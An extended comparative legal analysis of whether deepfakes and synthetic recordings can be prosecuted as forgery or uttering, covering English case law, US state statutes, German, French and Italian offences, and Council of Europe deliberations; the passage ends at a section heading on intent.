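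Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen got into Prestel, British Telecom's computer information service, by typing in other customers' identification numbers and passwords. Prosecutors said the two men had made a false instrument under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, namely the part of the computer that held these details while checking them. In the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), Lord Brandon rejected this because recording or storing information means preserving it "for an appreciable time" so that someone can retrieve it later, and Prestel erased the details once it had checked them. Like the Court of Appeal, he did not regret the failure of the "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into the Act. Parliament made such hacking a separate offence in 1990.

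The Court of Appeal had also found that the Prestel entries did not carry the two kinds of message. Lord Brandon described this test but called the question academic and declined to answer it, so the test has less authority than Card and Molloy suggest when they say he mentioned it with apparent approval.

### A recording as an instrument

Parliament's definition of an instrument includes "any disc, tape, sound track or other device" that holds recorded or stored information. A video file on a phone or a server easily meets it. A face that software generates during a live call may not, because the software discards each frame after sending it. On Lord Brandon's reading, the caller has probably not recorded or stored anything. If the other person records the call, a file will exist, but it will be an accurate record of what appeared on the screen.

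Ormerod and Laird also argue that an instrument must contain information that someone is meant to act on. They say that a man who makes a fake recording of the voice of William Gladstone, the Victorian prime minister, and sells it to collectors is not guilty of forgery, although he means to defraud them. They compare the recording to a fake of Shakespeare's will, which a collector buys as a curiosity and not to find out who inherits.

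Some fake voice recordings could still be instruments despite this example. A voicemail in which a finance director seems to tell a clerk to pay an invoice serves the same purpose as a signed letter, and the clerk is meant to act on it. The same cloning software could produce both recordings, but only the voicemail would be an instrument on Ormerod and Laird's view. A court that followed them would have to consider how the maker intended the recording to be used, as well as the file itself.

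### What the recording lies about

The voicemail is also false in the required sense. It purports to come from the director, who did not make it, just as a forged letter purports to come from its supposed signer. The video of the election official is harder to classify because it shows her but does not purport to come from her. If it looks like the county's own webcast, it is false because it purports to have the county's authority. If it looks like something a bystander filmed on a phone, it does not seem to come from anyone in particular.

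A prosecutor could then turn to section 9(1)(g), which covers false dates, places and circumstances of making. English judges have disagreed for decades about how broadly to read the words "otherwise in circumstances". In *R v Donnelly* (1984), a jeweller signed a valuation stating that he had examined some jewellery. There was no jewellery, and the valuation was part of a plan to cheat insurers. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for forgery because the paper purported to follow an examination that had never happened. Critics objected that this reasoning would make almost any written lie about the past a forgery.

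Another panel of the same court agreed with the critics in *Regina v Warneford and Gibbs* (1994), which concerned an employer's reference for a mortgage applicant from someone who had never employed him. The court held that the lie must concern the making of the document. A false statement that the document was made in front of named witnesses would qualify, but a lie about somebody's job would not.

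In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 2000)*, the Court of Appeal agreed with *Donnelly* but tried to limit it. A coach driver had operated his tachograph, a device that records driving and rest, so that it showed him taking a break while a second driver, who did not exist, was at the wheel. The court held that a document is false if it could properly be made only in certain circumstances and those circumstances did not exist. It accepted that if the driver had written the same lie by hand, the record would not have been a forgery.

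Ormerod and Laird find that distinction baffling, and Card and Molloy call the court's reasoning highly artificial. Their criticism is fair for valuations and references, which people write, but the court seems to have been closer to right about machine records. A handwritten log is only as reliable as the driver who wrote it, whereas a tachograph trace is supposed to result from the driving itself. People rely on video for the same reason, because they assume that a camera was present and that light from the event produced the picture. If software produced the picture, the video misrepresents how it was made as well as what happened.

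A fake recording is therefore usually false about both its origin and the world, and the second falsehood depends on the first. This is the best argument for treating it as a false instrument, and it may succeed even on the narrow reading in *Warneford*. Section 9(1)(g) mentions the place of making. A synthetic video of an official speaking on the steps of a county building purports to have been made in front of those steps, but it was not. No court in the cases the two textbooks discuss had to decide the point.

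The prosecutor must prove an intent to cause prejudice as well as falsity. Card and Molloy note that someone who fakes a birth certificate only to make people believe he comes from a noble family does not commit forgery. Many deceptive videos would fall outside the offence for the same reason.

A synthetic recording can more easily be a forgery under the Model Penal Code, because the Code's broad definition of "writing" includes recordings and a purpose to injure is enough. The man with the election video might well have such a purpose, if a court accepts that making voters miss the polls injures them. The prosecutor would still have to show that the video misrepresents its source or how it was made.

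### Three German offences and the gaps around them

The German Criminal Code deals with forgery in three sections. Section 267 covers counterfeit documents, where a document is a lasting, readable statement that shows who issued it and can serve as proof. Section 268 covers technical recordings, such as measurements or sequences of events that a device registers at least partly automatically. Section 269 covers data used as proof that would be a counterfeit document if people could read them directly. All three offences require the purpose of deceiving someone in legal dealings, so a wish to mislead the public is not enough.

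The finance director's voicemail fits section 269 fairly well, because it is a stored statement with an apparent issuer. A synthetic video of an explosion does not fit, because nobody in it states anything. It looks more like a false technical recording, but German lawyers have disputed whether ordinary photographs and films count as technical recordings, because a camera merely reproduces what is in front of it. A speed camera is an easier case because it adds a measurement.

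German writers on deepfakes have not focused mainly on forgery. The contents list of *Deepfakes* (2026), a criminal law thesis, puts the three forgery sections in a miscellaneous group with bodily injury and incitement, well after insult, fraud and image rights. In *Täuschend echt, strafrechtlich relevant*, an article assessing a proposed German deepfake offence, Härtlein (2025) finds that existing law works well when criminals use AI for familiar purposes. For example, a caller who uses a cloned voice to trick someone into sending money commits ordinary fraud.

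Härtlein identifies a gap in German law where a live deepfake is used to obtain information. If a caller poses as a patient in an online consultation and gets a doctor to reveal confidential details, the doctor commits no offence because the mistake is honest. The caller cannot commit the offence of betraying professional secrets, because only people who hold such secrets can do so. Nor has he distributed the patient's picture, because the doctor never receives a stored file. Härtlein concludes that this way of getting information is practically unpunishable unless the caller also uses false documents or causes a false entry in a public record. In both Germany and England, liability depends largely on whether the deception leaves a file.

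Barraclough and Barnes (2019), in *Perception inception*, were more reassuring about New Zealand. They listed more than a dozen bodies of rules that might apply to synthetic media, from defamation and privacy law to the Crimes Act, and doubted that the country needed substantial new legislation. But they expected enforcement to be difficult because experts are scarce, cases are slow and costly, and whoever is responsible for a fake can be hard to identify. These problems would also affect the enforcement of a new offence.

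### Hard cases

A criminal who leaves a clerk a fake voicemail in a cloned voice has made and used a false instrument. If he instead calls the clerk and uses software to change his voice as he talks, he has probably done neither, even though he says the same words for the same purpose. Both acts are fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, so he would be liable either way. But it would be odd for liability under a law meant to protect trust in recordings to depend on whether the software kept a copy.

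A synthetic video may show an invented event, such as an explosion at a refinery, without impersonating a real person. Most of section 9 then does not apply, because it concerns people who did not make or authorise the instrument. The argument about place and circumstances still applies, since the video purports to have been made near a burning refinery. Intending traders to sell shares at a loss would be intending prejudice, but a faker who only wants to frighten people has not committed forgery.

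If he instead hires actors and films a small, real fire with an ordinary camera, the footage is a real recording of what was in front of the camera. Ormerod and Laird point out that a document recording a sham transaction is not a forgery if the people who seem to have signed it really did, and staged footage is similar. It could mislead viewers just as badly as the synthetic version. A law limited to synthetic media would not cover it. Nor would the rule that a forged document must tell a lie about itself, unless a court applied the tachograph case generously.

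A genuine video with a false caption raises the same difficulty. Someone posts real footage of a riot and writes that it happened yesterday in another city. Ormerod and Laird discuss a car number plate that somebody has moved to a different car. They say that the plate is unchanged and that the car now purports to be one it is not, but a car is not a document. The riot footage is like the plate because it is accurate in itself but attached to the wrong event. The answer changes if the poster edits a false date into the picture, because the recording then purports to have been made on another day. A court might also treat the caption and video as a single instrument, as it can with a letter and its envelope, but this would be hard to justify where the caption is plainly the poster's own comment.

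AI-sharpened photographs show why it is unwise to define the offence by the technology. Barraclough and Barnes argue that software manipulates all digital media to some degree, so no policy can rest on a line between "fake" and "real". They would ask how extensive the manipulation is and whether it makes the recording a more or less reliable record of events. They also distinguish material that a device captured from material that somebody constructed, but recognise that many recordings contain both.

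Suppose a driver photographs a car leaving the scene of an accident and uses AI to sharpen the blurred number plate. If the software only increases the contrast, the picture still records what the camera caught. If it guesses a digit that the camera never resolved, it has constructed the detail the police will rely on, perhaps without the driver knowing. Under the 1981 Act, an alteration need not be important to make an instrument false, so the requirement of intent to prejudice has to exclude harmless retouching. A new offence without that requirement would need to specify that the alteration be material.

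Cases involving labels come closest to the old law of uttering. A comedian makes a video of a minister announcing a tax and puts "AI-generated" across the bottom. The video does not purport to be a real recording, so the comedian has not forged anything. Another person then crops out the label and sends the video to a newspaper as genuine. Under section 9(2), a person who alters an instrument so as to make it false is treated as having made a false instrument, so the second person is potentially a maker as well as a user. His guilt depends on the prejudice he intends. The comedian remains innocent even if the confusion later pleases him, because a person can commit forgery only when making the instrument.

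A website may show the label beside the video rather than in the picture, so downloaded copies lack it. A person who then presents a copy as real has altered nothing, but section 3 covers using a false instrument, whoever made it. The Act also covers copies. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forgery and Counterfeiting* cites *R v Ondhia* (1998), in which a man created a false shipping document only to fax it. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction although he never meant anyone to see the original paper. The ruling helps with digital fakes because the victim almost never sees the file that the maker first saved.

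### Recordings that do the work of documents

Judges, insurers, identity checkers and payment staff may have to make decisions based on a recording, much as a bank clerk has to decide whether to honour a cheque. In these cases the requirement of prejudice, which keeps many public hoaxes out of forgery law, is easy to meet because either somebody stands to lose money or somebody is performing a legal duty.

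The Forgery Act 1913 already covered fake evidence in court, listing tendering a forged document in evidence as one way of uttering it. In 1981 Parliament replaced the list with the single word "use". In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that appeared to show a witness giving testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice, blurred face and repeated expressions, and found that the video was a deepfake. In September 2025 she imposed a terminating sanction, which ended the plaintiffs' case without a trial.

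The civil court imposed that sanction for abuse of its own process, and the judge did not have to decide whether the video met the definition of forgery. It probably would under the English Act, because a false witness statement purports to come from someone who did not make it, and a judge who accepts one does so in performing a duty. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the person who submitted the video knew or believed it was false.

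Härtlein describes a case that would be harder to punish, in which an impostor uses a live deepfake to appear as a witness in a German civil hearing by video link and lies to the court. The offence of giving false testimony applies only to witnesses, whom a party must name and the court must summon. Härtlein argues that the impostor does not commit this offence because he is neither named nor summoned, although a real witness who merely lied about her age would.

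American rule-makers have concentrated on what evidence judges should admit. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. It is aimed at evidence acknowledged to be machine-generated, such as a software reconstruction of an accident, not at deepfakes. The comment period closed in February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

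The committee also drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes, but in 2025 it held the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. A party alleging that AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support such a finding. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The first requirement would make it harder to get a genuine recording excluded just by calling it fake. Neither rule would punish anyone, so they would complement an offence rather than replace it.

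The older law may treat a false document and a synthetic face differently when they are used to deceive an identity check. Ormerod and Laird say that a person who makes a false document to hold up to a webcam, so that somebody at the other end will read it and act on it, has clearly committed forgery. A fake passport would qualify. If the person instead wears a synthetic face, *Gold* suggests that there may be no instrument. Where the check is automated, the Act treats deceiving a machine like deceiving a person, but Ormerod and Laird doubt that this is enough if no human being acts on the result, and they think a machine cannot have a duty.

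*More* makes it harder to treat some synthetic recordings as forgeries. Suppose a man opens a bank account using a video with the synthetic face of a person who does not exist, and a month later sends another video with the same face to approve a withdrawal. The bank could say that the first video was false, but the second truthfully purports to come from the person who opened the account.

Insurance claims are simpler. Someone who sends an insurer synthetic photographs of a dented car acts much as Donnelly did with his jewellery valuation. The photographs purport to result from pointing a camera at a damaged car. If there was no such car, they satisfy the test from the tachograph case, and the intended loss to the insurer is plain. But the claimant is also guilty of fraud, which is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on what a photograph purports to be. Card and Molloy similarly comment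 that prosecutors in the tachograph case could have used a specific offence of making a false entry.

The best-known payment case is the fraud on Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues appeared to be present but were all fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million). A senior Hong Kong police officer said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add voices.

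If he was right, the fraudsters had stored recordings that purported to come from people who had not made them, and they intended an employee to act on the recordings at the company's expense. That is very close to forging a signed payment order. If they had generated the faces live, the English definition of an instrument might not have covered them, but the fraud would still have been a crime and the company would have lost the same money.

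The comparison with forgery is therefore strongest for recordings used to obtain a decision, and it fits them better than the comparison with banknotes. Like a signed order, such a recording has an apparent source and a recipient entitled to rely on it. But a new offence would add least in these cases, since most are already fraud or an abuse of a court's process. The clearest exceptions are Härtlein's impostors, who want information or influence over a case and do not need to take anybody's money.

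The man who sent the election video is at the other end of the range. English forgery law requires that he intended the recipients to accept the video as genuine in performing a duty. He would have met this requirement if he had sent it to polling staff to make them keep polling stations closed on the correct day. He did not meet it because he sent the video to voters, who have no duty to vote.

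## Laws that punish presenting a synthetic recording as genuine

Legislators in several countries have passed or drafted offences for deceptive recordings, so that prosecutors don't first have to show that a recording is a document. Some of these offences draw heavily on the offence of uttering. Most, though, protect the person whose face or voice the faker copied more than the people he deceived. The man with the election video would be guilty under only some of them.

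### Passers who did not make the fake

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) added an offence of digital forgery to the state's forgery chapter, right after the section based on the Model Penal Code. The offence concerns a "forged digital likeness", meaning a computer-generated image of an actual, identifiable person or an audio recording of such a person's voice. The likeness must closely resemble a genuine one and be likely to deceive a reasonable person. It must also lack the consent of the person it represents, and misrepresent them so materially that it changes the "fundamental character" of their appearance, speech or behaviour. That last condition should protect someone who only sharpens a blurred face.

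The intent requirement comes almost word for word from the older forgery section. The accused must intend to defraud or injure someone, or knowingly help another person do so.

The drafters defined the act less carefully. A person commits digital forgery if he "generates or creates and distributes" the likeness as genuine. The grammar is awkward, but on any natural reading he must have generated or created the fake, and the man with the election video only found it. Pennsylvania's older section covers anyone who utters a writing he knows to be forged, whoever forged it. The General Assembly copied that section's intent requirement but left out its uttering clause, so the new offence apparently does not cover someone who passes off another person's fake. A prosecutor could still charge the man under the older section, but would then face the old difficulty of showing that a video is a forgery,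 which a new offence could have removed.

Washington State's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) is much closer to uttering, the offence of passing off a forgery as genuine. It applies to anyone who knowingly distributes a forged digital likeness of another person "as a genuine visual representation or audio recording", regardless of who created it. Making the likeness is not an offence under the bill, whereas making a counterfeit banknote is a serious crime even if the maker never spends it.

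Washington's legislators put the offence under criminal impersonation, alongside pretending to be a police officer or a veteran. This is an odd place for it, because a person who shares a fake video under his own name is not impersonating anyone. The legislators could have extended forgery to recordings, but they left the definition of a "written instrument" unchanged. As a result, the new offence is a gross misdemeanour with a maximum of 364 days in jail, whereas forgery is a felony in Washington.

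A Washington prosecutor must also prove an intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone, or "any other unlawful purpose". The man with the election video did not want money and may not have meant to harass the official. The final phrase could cover him, but only if another law prohibits misleading voters about the date of an election. Both states require less knowledge than the crime of uttering does, because it is enough that the accused "reasonably should know" that the likeness is fake.

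Washington's definition requires a fake to be both "indistinguishable" from a genuine recording and likely to deceive a reasonable person. Pennsylvania's requires only close resemblance. The test in British law on banknotes is whether the fake is reasonably capable of passing as genuine. This suits recordings better than Washington's test, because a clumsy deepfake may fool thousands of people who watch it on their phones even if an expert called by the defence could point out its flaws.

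Both definitions may cover live calls better than English forgery law does, at least for faces. Washington's "visual representation" includes any moving picture "regardless of the media used", so it need not be a stored file. For voices, though, both statutes refer to an audio *recording*. A swindler who uses a synthetic face on a video call may therefore be distributing a forged likeness, but one who clones a voice on the telephone may not be.

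### Whether anybody has to present the fake as real

New Hampshire's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, in force since January 2025, does not require the offender to present the deepfake as genuine, the element that defines uttering. It applies to a person who knowingly "creates, distributes, or presents" a deepfake of an identifiable individual in order to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort that person, or to cause them other financial or reputational harm. The Reddit user who wanted a fake sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, and expected everyone to know it was fake, was proposing the kind of conduct this offence covers.

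In New Hampshire, the offence is a class B felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison. A second felony applies if the deepfake leads to the arrest of an identifiable person. The offender must then also pay that person's legal costs, or repay the state if it paid for the defence. No other law compared here deals so directly with fabricated evidence against an innocent person.

New Hampshire's offence would often not cover the man with the election video. He wanted voters to stay at home, and unless he also wanted to damage the official, he lacked the purpose the statute requires. The statute also defines a deepfake as a recording in which someone's face, body or voice "has been digitally altered", and a defence lawyer could argue that a video generated from scratch does not alter anything.

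Since 1970, it has been an offence in France to publish a montage of a person's words or image without consent, unless it is obviously a montage or expressly labelled as one. In 2024, Parliament amended article 226-8 of the penal code to cover algorithm-generated images and speech on the same conditions. The accused must act deliberately, as French law requires for offences of this grade unless a statute provides otherwise, but need not intend to injure or cheat anyone. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 for publishing online.

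Like the British banknote offence, the French article does not require an intent to defraud. It goes further than an uttering offence, under which a prosecutor would have to show that a video posted without comment was presented as real. In France, the man with the election video would be guilty with or without a caption, because he showed people a recording that was neither obviously synthetic nor labelled.

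### Harm that has happened and harm that somebody intends

Under article 612-quater of Italy's criminal code, passing off a synthetic recording as genuine is an offence only if it causes harm. Law 132 introduced the article in September 2025 (Apa and Marchisotti, 2025, *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law*). A person commits the offence by disseminating images, video or voices that they or someone else falsified with AI, without the victim's consent, and thereby causing the victim "unjust harm". The material must be capable of misleading people about whether it is genuine.

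The article punishes dissemination, so it covers people who spread a deepfake as well as those who make it. But an Italian prosecutor must prove that harm resulted, while the American prosecutor must prove only that the accused intended it. If the victim's friends expose a deepfake within minutes, it might cause too little harm for a conviction, even if the faker had planned to ruin her. The sentence is one to five years, which is heavy compared with the French one. Prosecutors generally need a complaint from the victim, with exceptions for cases involving minors and other vulnerable people, public officials, or connected offences. Police could do little about most counterfeiting if they needed a complaint from whoever was left with the fake note.

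Law 132 also raised the penalties for some older crimes. Article 294 punishes anyone who uses violence, threats or deception to stop another person exercising a political right, an offence that Apa and Marchisotti translate as political conspiracy. It now carries two to six years in prison if it involves deception by AI. The article fits the election video well, no matter whose face was in it, provided that at least one voter missed the polls because of the video.

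British law has no offence specific to deceptive deepfakes, but section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 covers some of the same conduct. A person commits the false communications offence by sending, without a reasonable excuse, a message that conveys information they know to be false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. That audience includes people who could foreseeably receive the message if someone forwards it. Only magistrates can try the offence, and they can impose up to six months in prison.

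Section 179 applies regardless of how the false information was produced, so it avoids most of the puzzles about what counts as a synthetic recording. Staged footage of a refinery fire and real footage of a riot with the wrong city in the caption both convey false information. The section also keeps the requirement of actual knowledge. However, missing an election is neither a psychological nor a physical harm, so the man with the election video would again escape liability. So would someone who used a fake explosion to move share prices, although fraud and market-abuse laws could apply.

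The table compares these offences with the first German draft. Courts can also impose fines under all the laws except Italy's article, which provides only for prison.

| Law | What is covered | Act | Mental element | Harm required | Exemptions and defences | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, § 4101.1 | Deceptive computer-generated image or voice of an identifiable person | Generating or creating it and distributing it as genuine | Intent to defraud or injure, or to help someone do so; knows or should know it is fake | None | Protected speech, police duties, toolmakers, access providers; reasonable notice is a defence | 5 years, or 7 in a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal |
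| Washington, RCW 9A.60.045 | Digital image or voice indistinguishable from a genuine one of an identifiable person | Distributing it as genuine | Intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or other unlawful purpose; knows or should know it is fake | None | Matters of political, artistic or public interest; online services and networks | 364 days |
| New Hampshire, RSA 638:26-a | Digitally altered media of an identifiable person | Creating, distributing or presenting it | Acts knowingly, with a purpose of harming the person | None | Satire, some news reports and paid election advertising, online services | 7 years |
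| Italy, art. 612-quater | AI-falsified images, video or voices able to mislead | Disseminating them without consent | Intent | Unjust harm to a person | None in the article | 5 years (minimum 1) |
| France, art. 226-8 | Montage or algorithmic image or speech of a person | Showing it to the public or a third party without consent | Intent, but no purpose of harming | None | Obvious or labelled fakes fall outside the offence | 1 year, or 2 online |
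| UK, Online Safety Act, s. 179 | Any message conveying false information | Sending it | Knowledge of falsity; intent to cause psychological or physical harm | None | Reasonable excuse; recognised news publishers and broadcasters | 6 months |
| Germany, Bundesrat draft of § 201b | Computer-made or altered content resembling a true recording of a person | Giving a third person access to it | Intent | Violation of the person's personality right | Overriding interests such as art, research and reporting | 2 years, or 5 in serious cases |

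### Germany's unfinished offence

German politicians have discussed a deepfake offence for at least five years. Deepfakes were on the agenda of the state justice ministers' conference in 2021, according to a comment by Universität Würzburg, and Bavaria later took a draft to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. The Bundesrat adopted it in July 2024 and sent it to the Bundestag, the elected chamber, whose term ended before it passed the bill. The Bundesrat decided on 11 July 2025 to introduce the same wording again, according to its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes* (2025).

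That draft would create section 201b of the criminal code, on violating personality rights "by digital forgery". Its content is closer to an earlier section, on intrusive photographs, than its title suggests. In German law, a personality right is a person's broad right to control how others portray them and to keep their private life private. It would be an offence to violate that right by giving a third person access to content, made or altered by computer, that looks like a faithful recording of the victim. The accused need not claim that the recording is real. The maximum sentence would rise to five years if the accused made the content public or if it concerned the victim's most intimate life.

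The explanatory text in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/1383* (2025) argues that requiring labels on deepfakes would be too weak a response to the injury done to the people shown. That makes sense if the injury is to a person's dignity, which a label may not repair. The argument is less convincing for a deepfake that harms people only by deceiving them, since a clear label would prevent the deception.

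The federal justice ministry then published its own version on 17 April 2026, according to the Lobbyregister (2026), the Bundestag's public register of lobbying. It kept the section number, 201b, but aimed the provision at deceptive content. BVDW (2026), a trade association for the digital industry, welcomed the provision, which it understood to cover non-sexual material and to target deception rather than a particular technology. This would move German law somewhat closer to uttering. The ministry covered sexual images in a separate section, 184k. Shortly before the draft appeared, the criminal law scholars Hoven, Friedrich and Schooltink (2026) had found that Germany's existing offences on pictures of people left gaps in the protection of sexual self-determination.

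On 7 October 2026 the federal cabinet approved the bill, which also covers voyeurism, sexual images and civil claims. Köver (2026) reported in *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* that the ministry had added an offence of running a fake account in another person's name, if the account could seriously damage that person's reputation. The actress Collien Fernandes had pointed out that the April draft would not have applied to her case, which involved alleged fake profiles. An offence limited to altered recordings would not cover a fake account that deceives people with genuine photographs.

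The bill was still not law in late November. Köver (2026) reported in *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses* on 23 November that the Bundesrat considered the bill too mild in several places and wanted higher penalties and fewer restrictions on the new offences. The German government must send its bills to the Bundesrat for comment before the Bundestag debates them, so the wording may well change again.

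### Events with no real person in them

In May 2023 an image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026) lists it among the harmful deepfakes that legislators should consider, along with a fabricated video announcing a coup in France. Yet most of the new offences would not apply to the Pentagon image, because it did not show an identifiable person. The Pennsylvania, Washington, New Hampshire and French laws all require one, as does the Bundesrat's draft. Italy's article requires harm to a person who has not consented, so it applies much more naturally to a picture of a person than to one of a building.

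Banknote offences protect anybody who might be handed a note, and a prosecutor does not have to name a victim. Legislators had practical reasons for not taking the same approach to synthetic recordings. An identifiable person in a recording can do some of what a banknote's issuer does, such as saying whether it is genuine or authorising a copy. The official in the election video can testify that she never made the announcement, and she could have authorised a synthetic version of herself. A recording of an invented explosion may have nobody who can authorise it, and finding witnesses to confirm that the explosion did not happen may take longer than asking the official what she said.

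But if legislators treat the person depicted as the issuer, they also let that person consent to the deception, while the people deceived have no say. Suppose a mayor hires a firm to make a synthetic video of him carrying children out of a flood that he actually watched from a hotel. He publishes it as real, and residents believe it. Because he agreed to the video, it falls outside the Pennsylvania, French and Italian offences. Washington's offence doesn't cover it either, because it requires a likeness of "another person".

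The British offence does not have this gap, but it requires an intent to cause psychological or physical harm. A hoaxer who posts a video to terrify people living beside a refinery may have that intent, but one who posts the same video for attention probably does not. None of the enacted laws makes it an offence simply to present a synthetic recording of any event as genuine while knowing it is not, though such a law would be the closest equivalent to the British banknote offence.

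### Labels, toolmakers and networks

A person who labels a fake is usually not passing it off, but these laws treat labels differently. In Pennsylvania, labelling is an affirmative defence, so the accused has to raise it and prove that he took "reasonable action" to notify viewers or listeners that the recording was fake. In France, the prosecutor has to prove that the fake had no label and was not obvious, because both are part of the offence. Washington's bill has no label defence, but one is hardly necessary, because a person who clearly labels a likeness as synthetic is not distributing it as genuine.

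Because Pennsylvania's defence requires "reasonable action", a comedian who writes "AI-generated" across a video of a minister has met it, even if a stranger later crops out the words and viewers believe the cropped version. The stranger should be the one who risks liability. Under the Washington bill he does, if he distributes the cropped video as genuine for one of the listed purposes. In Pennsylvania he can argue that cropping a video is not creating one. The definition of a forged likeness mentions "adapted or modified" material, but the list of prohibited acts does not.

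The Pennsylvania General Assembly left the courts to decide what counts as reasonable notice, and a small label in a corner or a line of text after the video ends may not qualify. In New Hampshire, a label does not excuse the creator, since a labelled fake can still embarrass its target. The state's statute does allow news organisations to show a deepfake in a genuine report about it if they clearly acknowledge that its authenticity is in question. It also exempts outlets that carry paid election advertising, as long as they do not alter or remove the sponsor's disclaimer.

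Dennett wanted AI companies to be strictly liable for the misuse of their products, but American legislators have done nearly the reverse. Pennsylvania's offence does not apply to "a provider or developer of any technology used in the creation" of a recording. Taken literally, this would exempt a developer who used his own software to forge a video and cheat his neighbour. A court would more likely hold that the exemption covers only supplying the tool. Even then, it seems to protect from this charge a firm that knows most of its customers are fraudsters.

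Pennsylvania and Washington also exempt companies that carry the files, such as internet providers. Washington limits its exemption to liability that arises "solely as a result of content provided by another person", so a platform that made and posted its own deepfake would not qualify. Washington's bill has no exemption for toolmakers because it punishes only distribution.

The widest exemption in Washington's bill covers distributing recordings "for matters of cultural, historical, political, religious, educational, newsworthy, or public interest", including art, satire and parody that the state or federal constitution protects. If the reference to the constitutions limits the entire list, the exemption only confirms rights that people already have. If it limits only art, satire and parody, the exemption covers anything political, and the man with the election video would be free to post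 it. The drafters probably meant to protect commentary, but a defendant could use the clause to justify a lie about the polls.

The European Union regulates labels mainly through its AI Act, which requires people and firms that use AI to produce deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with some exceptions. Peralta Gutiérrez stresses that this is market regulation with administrative penalties, and that it does not apply to purely personal, non-professional use of AI. The Act's drafters had firms in mind, rather than private citizens who pass off videos that somebody else generated.

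### Civil claims and federal law

A victim may want compensation or the removal of a recording more than the criminal prosecution of its distributor. Washington's legislators dealt with civil claims separately, in Substitute Senate Bill 5886 (2026). Köver reports that the German bill would give people a right to have platforms delete unlawful content. Spanish legislators are considering a presumption of harm in some image-rights cases, and a rule that consent to one use of a picture does not extend to AI-generated versions of it in another setting. These claims generally belong to the person depicted, so a voter who stayed home because of a fake video of someone else would have little basis for suing.

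In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including computer-generated ones, without their consent. Like most laws on sexual deepfakes, it does not require deception.

### What European governments would agree to

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has been deciding whether its member states should coordinate their criminal laws on deepfakes. In January 2026 it sent a questionnaire to the 19 national delegations in its working group on AI and criminal law, and 16 answered. Peralta Gutiérrez, a Spanish judge who advises the group, reports the results.

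Support was strongest for covering sexual deepfakes made without consent and deepfakes of child sexual abuse, with only two states opposed in each case. Ten states wanted to include fraud, scams and impersonation, and three did not. Ten also wanted to cover fabricated evidence in criminal proceedings, while Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and the United Kingdom were against it. Eight states supported covering deepfakes that seriously harm someone's reputation, and eight supported covering those that intentionally mislead the public in ways that seriously affect democracy, public order or security. Some delegations thought these two categories were too vague or worried about freedom of expression.

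Governments therefore agreed most where the victim and the injury are easiest to identify, and least about deceiving the public. The Dutch delegation explained that its country's criminal prohibitions are technology-neutral, so a "no" on the form might mean only that existing law already covers the conduct, not that the government is indifferent to public deception. The answers don't show such differences because the form allowed only yes or no for each type of deepfake.

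Twelve states supported some kind of international instrument. Eleven of them chose a non-binding recommendation, four a protocol to an existing treaty, and three a new convention, with some states accepting more than one form. Germany and the United Kingdom opposed any instrument, although Germany was then preparing its own national offence.

The working group confirmed in February 2026 that it would write a recommendation, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026). In May it reviewed a first draft and widened the scope from sexually explicit images to intimate ones. It planned to examine a revised text section by section in October. Separately, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asked in May for proposals for a legal instrument on information manipulation by foreign states, which could cover invented events as well as fake people. The German delegation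 objected to the instrument making any such manipulation a crime.

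## What the person passing on a fake must know and intend

A prosecutor who charges someone with passing off a deepfake usually has to prove both what the defendant believed about the recording and what they wanted to achieve by presenting it as real. These are separate because a man may know that a video is fake but share it only to amuse his friends, while an angry employee may believe that a fake recording of her manager is real and share it to get him sacked.

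### From knowledge to carelessness

The accused is most blameworthy when he knows the recording is fake, meaning that he is sure or practically sure of it. He is almost as blameworthy when he thinks it is very probably fake and deliberately avoids finding out, perhaps by refusing to open a fact-check that a friend has sent him. American courts generally treat such avoidance as equivalent to knowledge. A reckless person is aware of a substantial risk that the recording is fake and goes ahead without justification. A negligent person never notices the risk, although a reasonable person would have.

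The difference between recklessness and negligence matters most. A jury must decide what someone was thinking to find him reckless, but it can find him negligent by comparing his conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

Parliament's offence of passing a counterfeit banknote requires knowledge or belief. Pennsylvania and Washington State require only negligence, using the words "knows or reasonably should know". Washington's text begins with "knowingly distributes", so a defence lawyer could argue that the accused must know the likeness is forged, but that reading would make "reasonably should know" redundant. BakerHostetler (2025), an American law firm, reads the law as covering anyone who should have known. Both states may have set a lower bar than the Model Penal Code, which requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care before negligence is criminal.

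In Pennsylvania the lower standard will rarely matter, because the offence apparently covers only people who made the fake, and they nearly always know what they made. An exception might be someone who asks an AI tool to restore a damaged recording of a colleague and does not realise that the tool filled the gaps with made-up words. In Washington, where the offence covers anyone who distributes a fake as genuine, the lower standard could decide many cases.

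### What the accused wanted

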